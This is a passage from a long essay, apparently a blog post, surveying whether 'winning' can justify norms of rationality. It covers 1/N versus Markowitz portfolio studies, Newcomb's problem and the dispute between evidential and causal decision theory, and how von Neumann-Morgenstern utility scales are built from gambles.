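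Raemon had already conceded part of this, since he counts choosing the right tool for a problem as a central skill of rationality. He separates two claims that the slogan conflates, noting that a move can be rational even if studying rationality didn't help the person make it. This distinction seems right to me. Someone who follows a good local custom without thinking may do as well as someone who spent a year comparing customs, and neither can use the slogan to judge whether that year of study would be worthwhile.

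### Splitting the money equally

Researchers can define winning more precisely by fixing a task and a measure of success before they compare methods. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is a leading figure in one such research programme, ecological rationality, in which researchers judge a procedure by how well it works in the environment where people use it. A simple rule of thumb may beat an elaborate calculation in one environment and lose to it in another, so on this approach no procedure is rational or irrational in itself.

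One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples concerns Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on choosing investments. Markowitz's method, mean-variance optimisation, is meant to find the portfolio with the highest average return for a given amount of variation. Collins reports in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that Markowitz instead divided his own retirement savings equally.

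DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested the equal split against 14 optimising methods on seven sets of investment data. None of the 14 was consistently better. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the procedure. They used 120 months of past returns to estimate the figures each method required, calculated the resulting portfolio, and recorded what it earned the following month. They then moved forward one month and repeated these steps until the data ran out.

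Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the data sets. The "hindsight" column shows what Markowitz's method would have achieved if the investor had known the averages and correlations for the whole period in advance.

| Investments | Markowitz's method, with hindsight | Markowitz's method, using past data | Equal split |
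|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock indexes and a world index | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Optimising is much better than splitting equally for someone who knows the true figures, and much worse for someone who has to estimate them. DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with an example. Two investments both really return 8 percent a year on average, with the same variation and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. An investor mistakenly estimates the first at 9 percent. When two investments vary equally, the method weights them in proportion to these amounts:

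- First investment: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- Second investment: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635 percent and −535 percent. The investor should therefore borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in one investment to buy more of an almost identical one, because of an error of one percentage point. An equal split avoids this mistake because it uses no estimates.

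The researchers calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 investments, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. They used the equal split only as a benchmark and were not recommending it. In their simulations, optimising won when the data covered a long period, when there were few investments, and when the best portfolio was far better than the equal one. Researchers who study ecological rationality look for results like this, which tie each method to the conditions under which it works.

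Collins reports a later objection from Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, who blame optimisation's poor results on short runs of past data, not on the method itself. In February 2009, US shares had returned an average of about −5.7 percent over the previous five years, against roughly 3 percent for bonds. No sensible investor would have used those figures as a forecast, because on that forecast nobody would hold shares. With longer records, or even rough but plausible guesses, these critics found that optimised portfolios did better than equal ones. Hsu and colleagues (2018), however, argue that most of the reported gains from optimising disappear after correcting for researchers' habit of trying many methods and publishing the ones that worked. Collins concludes that he should stop repeating the 500-year figure, but that nobody has clearly shown the complex methods to be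 better.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat the equal split on every data set and every measure. But the original methods now had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the original study. At the 10 percent significance level they used, luck alone might have produced about seven. They think optimising did better because markets have become more volatile. If they are right, the equal split did well up to 2004 partly because markets were calmer.

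The result also depends on choices an investor must make before using either method. Someone with two bonds and three shares could split her money equally among the five investments and hold 60 percent in shares, or split it equally between bonds and shares and hold 50 percent. Not everyone aims to maximise the Sharpe ratio, either. Collins points out that a strategy can score well on it for years by making small, steady gains while running a risk of ruin that hasn't yet materialised.

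Markowitz gave a different reason for his 50-50 split. He said he would feel stupid if shares soared and he had none, and equally stupid if they crashed and he had put everything into them. He wanted to avoid regret, which the study did not measure. His choice may have been good for him even if the critics are right about Sharpe ratios.

### Four meanings of good performance

In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) ask whether good performance can tell people which norms of rationality to adopt. They consider four possible meanings of "performing well" and argue that each either allows too much or depends on principles that performance alone can't justify.

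Winning might mean never following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan. Many arguments for expected utility theory show that people with inconsistent preferences can be led into such plans. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept this requirement but think it rules out very little. A person who meets it must act as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, but the requirement doesn't determine which set, and she need not calculate with them.

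Suppose the woman with two job offers can say only that the start-up's chance of success is between 5 and 20 percent. If she values only pay, the start-up is worth between 44,000 and 116,000 to her, and the safe job 60,000. Neither job is better across the whole range. Some rules let her choose either one and plan ahead so that she never accepts a sure loss. The need to avoid sure losses therefore doesn't determine which job she should take, or even whether she should settle on a single probability.

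"Performing well" might instead mean doing well in the long run. Suppose a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Some methods of trying the machines and gradually favouring the better ones guarantee that her average winnings will approach those of the best machine. But this guarantee assumes she sees what each attempt earns and can always try again. The self-torturer can't try again, because he can never turn his dial back. DiGiovanni and Clifton, who work on AI safety, are concerned with decisions that might lead to an irreversible catastrophe. In these decisions, people can observe only indirect signs of success and may get no further attempts.

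DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that a method's good record is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it work before is still at work now. It makes sense to rely on gut feeling to judge someone's character but not to pick shares, because we have some idea why intuition would succeed at one and fail at the other. An investor who reads in the investment studies that equal splitting did well until 2004 has to decide whether today's markets are similar enough, which the record up to 2004 doesn't show. If she relies on her past success at making such judgements, she needs a reason to trust that record too.

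People also reject a rule because its recommendations seem wrong. DiGiovanni and Clifton have often heard that a theory must be mistaken if it implies that nobody can tell whether trying to do good will do good. They find this argument strange from anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because that person is judging a rule by whether its advice looks right rather than by what following it leads to.

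Their case seems weaker to me here. They would instead rely on principles such as preferring simpler explanations, favouring hypotheses that fit the evidence, and deferring to people who know more. They say we should accept these because our "philosophical conscience" can't deny them. If an intuition about a general principle can count in its favour, it isn't obvious why an intuition about a particular recommendation shouldn't count too.

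One commenter on the essay said he knew no one who thought avoiding sure losses was enough to settle how to act, and complained that the authors seldom named their opponents. The authors answered that arguments from sure loss are common and that they had heard the other claims in discussion, but agreed that more citations would have helped. Another commenter objected that "winning" is loose enough to include fitting the evidence and taking good advice. The authors replied that this looseness was the problem they were pointing out, because people appeal to winning as though it had already settled which norms to follow.

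A commenter made the most direct challenge, arguing that the supposedly independent principles are themselves judged by results. People prefer simpler explanations because these have usually turned out to be correct, and they would stop if this preference began to mislead them. That is probably true of how people come to trust such principles. But DiGiovanni and Clifton had anticipated the argument in a footnote quoting Yudkowsky. Suppose one hypothesis is that simplicity was a good guide until 8 October 2007 and then stopped being one, and another is that it will always be a good guide. Both fit all the evidence up to that date equally well, and preferring the second because it is simpler relies on the principle in question. People can revise their principles in light of results, but they already need some principle to infer anything about the next case from past results.

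## Can results show which decision rule is right?

Yudkowsky's case for judging ways of choosing by their results drew on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A woman stands before a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both, and she keeps whatever is inside. Yesterday a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Its forecasts are right 99 times in 100, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. She knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

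| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

To calculate an expected value, she has to weight these outcomes by probabilities, which she can do in two ways. This difficulty didn't arise in the choice between two jobs, because the start-up's chance of success was the same whether or not the woman joined. Here her choice is strong evidence of which column she is in, although it doesn't affect the column.

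Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about the results. Its followers weight each outcome by the probability of the state given that they perform the act:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

By this rule she should take one box. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that she can expect to bring about the best results. Its followers don't treat the act as evidence about things it can't affect, so they use the same probability for both options. If p is the probability that the million is there, the calculation is:

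- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so she should take both.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce that makes the causal reasoning more intuitive. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that on Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. The million has either been in your account since Friday or it hasn't, so refusing the bill looks like throwing away a thousand dollars.

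Philosophers have not agreed on Newcomb's problem in 57 years, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames their habit of treating it as a fantasy. With these payoffs, evidential theorists should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, and Neal argues that a real predictor could do that well by exploiting ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks people facing such a predictor should clearly take both boxes.

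He treats a nearly perfect predictor differently. In his view, it could succeed only by simulating the person's thoughts, and if a simulated mind is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Her choice may then cause the prediction, so causal decision theory also favours one box. This would narrow the dispute but not end it, because the theories still conflict when the predictor is right only 60 percent of the time. The expected values under evidential decision theory are then 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for both, while causal decision theory still favours taking both.

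### If you're so smart

People who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose there were no millions to be had. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

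The taunt can easily become a bad argument. The average winnings, 990,000 for one-boxers and 11,000 for two-boxers, are the same as the evidential expected values of the two acts. So, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, anyone who assumes that the rational act is the one with the higher average has assumed evidential decision theory. He suggests a fairer argument, that the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer is that they choose better.

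To test that explanation, Wells invents a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but yesterday's visitor looked only at people's eyes and put in the million for anyone who seemed to have blue ones. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes a thousand. Blue is far richer, but leaves 1,000 dollars behind each month and gains nothing by doing so. Green could not have done better. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a feature that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells argues that one-boxers are then rich for the same reason as Blue, because they have a feature that brings them a better opportunity.

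An evidential theorist can point out that the two cases differ in what the chooser knows. Green knows the colour of her eyes, so taking one box would tell her nothing new about the money, and evidential theorists agree that she should take both. The woman in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what her scan showed, and her choice is evidence about it. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters to what she should do.

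Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, whatever rationality turns out to be, and regretfully concluded that they could not. Suppose the predictor instead announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking one box is the irrational choice, then taking one box is excellent news, because it means the million is almost certainly there. But an act that brings the best news is rational by evidential standards. The same contradiction follows if taking both boxes is the irrational choice, so no such predictor is possible.

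An evidential theorist can therefore never be sure, when she chooses, that the rational choice is the one that leaves people poor. A causal theorist facing Newcomb's problem can be sure of this, but she thinks it doesn't prove her rule wrong. Lewis called the resulting disagreement a standoff.

### When the evidential theorist is poorer

Evidential theorists don't always end up richer. Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, which shares its title with Lewis's paper, describes a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether her bet will win.

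The bettor hears in advance whether she will win her bet. A bet on the Red Sox pays more than a bet on the Yankees if it wins and costs less if it loses. An evidential theorist therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal theorist backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, answers that people should judge a choice by the results the chooser could foresee from her evidence at the time. Once the bettor knows she will win, betting on the Red Sox has the better foreseeable return. Schwarz replies that Ahmed's "foreseeable return" is the expected payoff calculated with evidential probabilities, so Ahmed is testing whether a rule agrees with evidential decision theory.

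Wells constructs a more elaborate case, meant to give everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or a bill for 4,000. You must take the box, but you can take it for free or pay 3,000 for it. Paying doesn't change the contents, so it looks like a waste of money.

After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecasts that you will take the box for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor forecasts that you will pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. You may look at the light for free before you decide, but deciding without looking costs 2,000.

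Suppose for simplicity that the forecasts are always right. An evidential theorist who has looked at the light works out these values:

| | Pay 3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 for certain | ⅔ × 6,000 − ⅓ × 4,000 = 2,667 |
| Light off | ⅓ × 3,000 − ⅔ × 7,000 = −3,667 | −4,000 for certain |

When the light is on, paying is a sign that the forecast was "pay", in which case the box must hold the cheque. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sign that it holds the bill. So she will pay whether the light is on or off. But before she looks, paying for the box is worth −2,000 on average and taking it for free is worth 1,000. She knows that looking will lead her to pay, so she gives up 2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing 1,000 a round on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, ignores what it suggests about the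 forecast, takes the box for free and gains 1,000 a round.

The coin toss doesn't explain the evidential theorist's losses, since it works the same way for everyone. Wells considers the objection that she would do just as well as the causal theorist if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. He answers that the causal theorist can't commit herself either and still makes money, so the inability to commit doesn't explain the difference between them.

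Someone who shares Ahmed's view could reply that the two players don't face the same choice at the start. The evidential theorist believes that looking will lead her to pay, and the other player doesn't, so looking has a foreseeable return of −2,000 for the evidential theorist and 1,000 for the other player. Each does the best she can given what she believes. But the evidential theorist is at a disadvantage because she correctly believes that she will go on following evidential decision theory.

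### Whose long run?

Both sides talk about what would happen if people played many times, and Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, asks which long run makes for a fair comparison. His paper is a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Someone who always takes one box will therefore find the million there in 90 percent of rounds, and someone who always takes both will find it in 10 percent. The table gives the average result of each choice in each of these long runs:

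| | Erica's long run (million there 90% of the time) | Chloe's long run (million there 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Take both boxes | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Erica compares her long-run average, 900,000, with Chloe's, 101,000. Chloe compares the two choices within a single column of the payoff table, where taking both boxes always yields 1,000 more.

Erica agrees that some comparisons are unfair. She and Chloe once played a version with two transparent boxes and saw that the million was missing. Another player, Fred, saw the million and still left the thousand behind. Fred ended up richer than Erica, but she doesn't conclude that he was more rational, because his evidence was different. She thinks people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Chloe thinks that a difference in the money available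 also makes a comparison unfair, whether or not the players can see the difference.

Chloe's method has a problem in a game with two doors. The predictor, now 80 percent reliable, puts 100 dollars behind the door it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door wins an average of 20 dollars a round, but with the money in the same places, the white door would have won her an average of 80. The same is true with the colours reversed, so Chloe has to call both choices irrational. She tries to repair the method by comparing different ways of mixing the two doors. But she realises that if the money stays where it was for one mixture, the predictor can't still be 80 percent reliable about a player who uses another. Erica concludes that the comparison is unfair.

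Chloe then stops looking for a shared long run and measures how much people's choices added compared with the alternative, instead of how much money they have at the end. Taking both boxes adds 1,000 and taking one loses 1,000. Either door loses 60, so either is permissible. She compares this to judging an investor who inherited a fortune by what his decisions contributed rather than by how rich he is.

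Chloe's standard has an uncomfortable result in another game. One envelope always holds 20 dollars. The other holds 100 if the predictor, which is right 90 percent of the time, expected the player to take the 20, and nothing otherwise. Players who take the risky envelope average 10 dollars, which is 10 less than the other envelope would have given them. Players who take the 20 get on average 70 less than the risky envelope would have given them, because it usually holds 100 when they leave it. The risky choice has the smaller shortfall, so by Chloe's standard players must make it, even though they average 10 when they could have had 20. She accepts this and says that the world can make people poor for being rational.

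Erica finds the result silly, and it is odd advice for a game whose point is to make money. But by her own standard, she gets credit for a million that she agrees she did nothing to cause. They end the conversation still disagreeing.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene thinks the argument becomes clearer if we treat it as a question about experimental design. A pharmacist varies the medicine, holds other things constant and measures how patients do. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, and has to decide what to vary.

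One experiment varies the act while holding fixed everything the act can't cause, including the prediction. Taking both boxes then yields 1,000 more. A second experiment varies the act but lets the prediction vary with it, since the two are correlated, and one-boxers do better. Greene notes that the second experiment measures a correlation and not an effect, which is unlikely to bother an evidential theorist.

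The experiment that interests Greene most varies the decision theory people follow. If the predictor examines people who already follow a theory, the theory can influence the prediction even though the final act can't. People whose theory tells them to take one box tend to get a million, and this time the theory causes the difference in winnings.

The transparent version separates the three experiments further. The predictor fills the boxes by the same rule, but the player sees the contents before choosing:

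| What the experiment varies | Ordinary problem | Transparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction held fixed | Take both | Take both |
| Acts, with the prediction free to vary | Take one | Take both |
| Decision theories | Take one | Take one |

In the transparent problem, evidential theorists can already see what is there, so they take both boxes. Causal theorists also take both. The predictor expects this, so both groups usually find the million missing. Someone whose theory tells her to leave the thousand even when she can see the million usually finds the million there. Greene thinks the wealth of evidential theorists in the ordinary problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't carry over to the transparent one. He calls a theory that aims to do well in both problems "success-first".

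His approach doesn't favor every act that is correlated with a good outcome. In a well-known case, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that some condition tends to cause both. Neither her choice nor her theory affects whether she has the condition, so if she refrained, she would lose the pleasure of smoking without protecting herself from cancer.

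Greene also sets conditions for a fair test. Participants must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to reason, and rewards must not depend on the theory itself. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks Newcomb's predictor meets the last condition, because it rewards only the choice it expects. But if the prediction was made before the player was born, no theory she adopts can influence it, so the experiment can't measure her theory's effect.

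Greene's reason for varying theories is that a person's rationality shouldn't be one more obstacle to getting what she wants. Causal theorists can accept much of this. Schwarz, who would take both boxes, agrees that anyone who could decide how to reason before the prediction should decide to become a one-boxer. He adds that Newcomb's problem doesn't include that decision. By the time the woman chooses, the prediction has been made, and she can only choose between two acts. An experiment can show that having held a one-boxing theory was profitable. Concluding that she should now follow that theory takes a further premise, which causal theorists reject.

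### Is any measure neutral?

Two groups' winnings are evidence about how they chose only if both groups faced the same choice. In Schwarz's example, the host of a dinner for decision theorists offers causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for causal decision theory.

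Schwarz argues that which theory does best depends on how we decide who faces the same choice. Ahmed groups people who have the same information when they choose, and then one-boxers win the ordinary problem. Schwarz prefers to group people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and then two-boxers win by 1,000. On functional decision theory, a more recent rival, people should take one box in both versions. Its supporters group a player who sees the million with one who sees an empty box, and then people who follow the theory win the transparent problem. Schwarz admits that he can't defend his grouping without assuming what he wants to prove, and he thinks the others can't defend theirs without doing the same.

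The same difficulty arises when we score acts with a formula. If we score them by their evidential expected value, evidential decision theory can't lose, because its rule is to choose the act with the highest score. Causal decision theory can't lose either if we score acts by their causal expected value. To judge between the theories, we would need a third measure and a reason to prefer it that doesn't come from either theory.

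Both sides agree about what is worth having. One of Neal's conditions for the problem is that participants care only about the money they receive and value each dollar equally. Erica and Chloe agree on every figure in their table but disagree about which figures to compare, so measuring success in dollars doesn't settle which of them succeeded.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what performance means. He proposes taking the point of view of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a particular theory, perhaps through education, and scoring each theory by the average utility people would have if they all followed it.

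Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well on this measure as evidential decision theory. He also proves that his own "personal decision theory", which tells each person to do what will be best for her individually, does at least as well as any other theory. The proofs assume that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to consider, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

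The result depends heavily on the assumption about beliefs. For causal decision theory, it means that people know the average effect of each act in the population, while for personal decision theory, it means that each person knows exactly what would happen to her if she performed each act. Someone who knew that much could pick the winning lottery ticket, so it isn't surprising that personal decision theory does best.

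In Newcomb's problem the other assumption can fail, because the theory people follow may affect the prediction as well as the act. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theorists to take one box, and that theories leading to the same act also lead to the same predictions. The average payoff is then:

average payoff = 1,000 × (share who take both) + 1,000,000 × (share predicted to take one)

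Suppose the predictor can detect how people reason. If everyone followed evidential decision theory, it would predict that 90 percent would take one box, and if everyone followed causal decision theory, only 10 percent. The evidential population would average 900,000 and the causal one 1,000 + 100,000 = 101,000. Now suppose the predictor uses only people's age and schooling, and predicts that 60 percent will take one box whatever theory they follow. Then the evidential population would average 600,000 and the causal one 601,000.

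In general, causal decision theory wins if switching everyone to it from evidential decision theory would raise the chance of a "both boxes" prediction by less than 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. Different theories can therefore win against two predictors with equally good records, because the result depends on whether the predictor would still be accurate if people changed how they reason.

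Sjölander's measure is clear but not neutral. He scores a theory by what would happen if an outsider imposed it, so he counts effects and ignores mere correlations. An evidential theorist needn't accept that. He also counts the theory's effect on the prediction, which a causal theorist thinks is irrelevant once the boxes have been filled. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt. A policy-maker choosing what to teach and a woman looking at two boxes have different decisions to make, and there may be no reason for one score to guide both.

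Even with equal opportunities and an agreed way of counting, no theory can win everywhere if we allow the kind of problem that *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes. For any theory X, the player may take only one of two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars or an opaque one. Whoever sets up the game works out what X permits, then leaves the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and puts 2,000 dollars in it otherwise. The player knows this.

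| What theory X permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of X gets | A rival could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Either box | 0 | 1,000 or 0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, a follower of X may do as well as the rival, but following X doesn't guarantee it. The game doesn't require anyone to predict the player, and the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, so followers of X can't say they were offered less, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Changing X to handle this game only creates a new theory, and someone can build a new game for that one.

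One of the three replies Skalse considers is that the game is an unfair test of X. But a follower of X is free to take the better box and gets the same as anyone else who makes the same choice, so it is hard to state a principle that excludes the game. Greene's rule against rewarding people for the theory they follow doesn't clearly exclude it, since the boxes' contents depend on X but not on whether the player follows X.

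Another reply is that followers of X and their rivals don't face the same problem. If they know their own theories, they can predict their own choices, so their beliefs about how the acts relate to the contents differ. But the same reasoning would rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where people who know their own theory can work out what the opaque box probably holds.

The remaining reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box even though others do better. If X permitted the opaque box, that box would be empty, so anyone following X can be sure of at most 1,000. But the rival who takes the opaque box and gets 2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either. What is rational would then depend on which theory a player already follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems after all.

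## Where do the utilities in expected utility come from?

People who argue about Newcomb's problem can agree on a scale because the stakes are money and they assume that every dollar counts equally. Most decisions have no such scale. The woman with two job offers knows which salaries she prefers, but not how large the gaps between them are for her. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that people could measure such gaps by considering gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out a full theory along these lines in 1944.

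### Building a scale from gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory explains the method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0, so Bangkok's utility is somewhere in between. To find it, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam. She will take the ticket if it is almost sure to win Cardiff, and Bangkok if the ticket is almost sure to win Amsterdam, so we vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at 75 percent, the ticket's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok's utility is also 0.75.

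Now suppose she considers Dublin in the same way and finds it as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, so its utility is 0.5. She can use these numbers to compare gambles she has never thought about. One prize draw offers an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin. Another offers a 60 percent chance of Cardiff and a 40 percent chance of Amsterdam.

- Bangkok or Dublin: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625
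- Cardiff or Amsterdam: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

She should enter the draw for Bangkok or Dublin. Replacing each prize with the ticket she considers equally good gives her an even chance of a ticket with a 75 percent chance of Cardiff or one with a 50 percent chance. Overall, she has a 62.5 percent chance of Cardiff and otherwise gets Amsterdam, which is better than a 60 percent chance. On this scale, a gamble's expected utility is the chance of Cardiff, the best outcome, in the ticket she considers equally good.

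The woman with two job offers can do the same. If 500,000 has a utility of 1 and 20,000 a utility of 0, the utility of the safe job is the start-up's chance of success at which she would be indifferent between the two jobs. She doesn't need a formula, such as pay or its square root, to find it. If that chance is 15 percent, the safe job has a utility of 0.15, and she should turn down a start-up with a 10 percent chance of success.

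### The four axioms

The method works only if the traveller's preferences fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated what they had to assume as axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Otherwise she might have no answer when we ask her to compare Bangkok with a ticket.
- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Otherwise we couldn't place her options on a single line.
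- Continuity: given three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. This guarantees that there is a number for us to find.
- Independence: if she likes one prize at least as much as another, she likes a gamble at least as much when it offers that prize in place of the other, with everything else about the gamble unchanged. This is what allowed us to replace Bangkok with a ticket inside the prize draw.

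They also assumed that she cares only about the overall chance of each final prize, so a lottery whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries is as good to her as a single lottery with the same overall chances.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This representation theorem doesn't imply that she calculates anything or has ever heard of utility.

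Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death would be worth taking for ten dollars. This can look unreasonable, and many people say they would never accept such a gamble, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which also carries a small risk of death. Completeness and independence have more determined critics.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a fair lottery, but nobody tells the woman with two offers how likely the start-up is to succeed. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The basic idea is that if someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads more likely. But Savage had to assume that people have preferences about some very strange acts. For every outcome, there has to be an act that produces it whatever happens.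 Thoma's example is an act that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow.

### Why "twice as much utility" means nothing

We chose 0 and 1 for the ends of the traveller's scale only because they are convenient. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4, since it is still three quarters of the way up:

| Holiday | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 1 to 5 |
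|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Dublin | 0.5 | 3 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |

Each number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. In general, if a scale u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. For a gamble with probabilities p₁ to pₘ and utilities u₁ to uₘ, the new expected utility is:

p₁(au₁ + b) + … + pₘ(auₘ + b) = a(p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ) + b

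If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, each gamble's expected utility changes in the same way, because the probabilities add up to 1. The order of the gambles therefore stays the same. The two prize draws now score 3.5 and 3.4 instead of 0.625 and 0.6.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that no other scales describe the same preferences, so only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In the table, Cardiff has twice the utility of Dublin on one scale and only five thirds of it on the other, so we learn nothing about the traveller from "twice as much utility". Temperature works the same way. 20 degrees Celsius is twice the number of 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

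We can meaningfully compare the gaps between her utilities. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. But we can't compare her utilities with another person's, because we chose the ends of each person's scale separately.

### What the rule can advise

Whether "maximise expected utility" is useful advice depends on what utilities are. On the view Thoma calls constructivism, they are numbers that only provide a convenient summary of a person's preferences. On the view she calls realism, they measure something in the person's mind that helps to explain those preferences and exists whether or not anyone has constructed a scale for it.

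Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were realists who identified utility with pleasure and the absence of pain. As an account of rational choice, this view would make it irrational to give up some of one's own pleasure for another person's happiness. Modern realists therefore usually take utility to measure how strongly a person wants something, including another person's happiness.

For a constructivist, the advice to maximise expected utility is strange. Thoma points out that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on them, and that anyone else has no utilities to maximise. For example, to find the utility of the safe job, the woman with two offers had to say what chance of success would tempt her to join the start-up. When she said 15 percent, she had already decided to take the safe job if the chance was 10 percent.

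Constructivists usually conclude that the rule amounts to a requirement that preferences satisfy the axioms. This can still help. The traveller's views about simple tickets determined which prize draw she should enter, and she might not have seen that for herself. But if she firmly prefers the other draw, the axioms show only that some of her preferences must change. She could change her mind about the draw or about how good Bangkok is. Similarly, the swimmer who intended to race but not to register could become coherent in several ways.

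James Dreier and David Velleman defend constructivism. Velleman argues that people have a reason to satisfy the axioms because doing so makes them easier for themselves and others to understand. That may be a good reason to be consistent, but it has little to do with getting what one wants.

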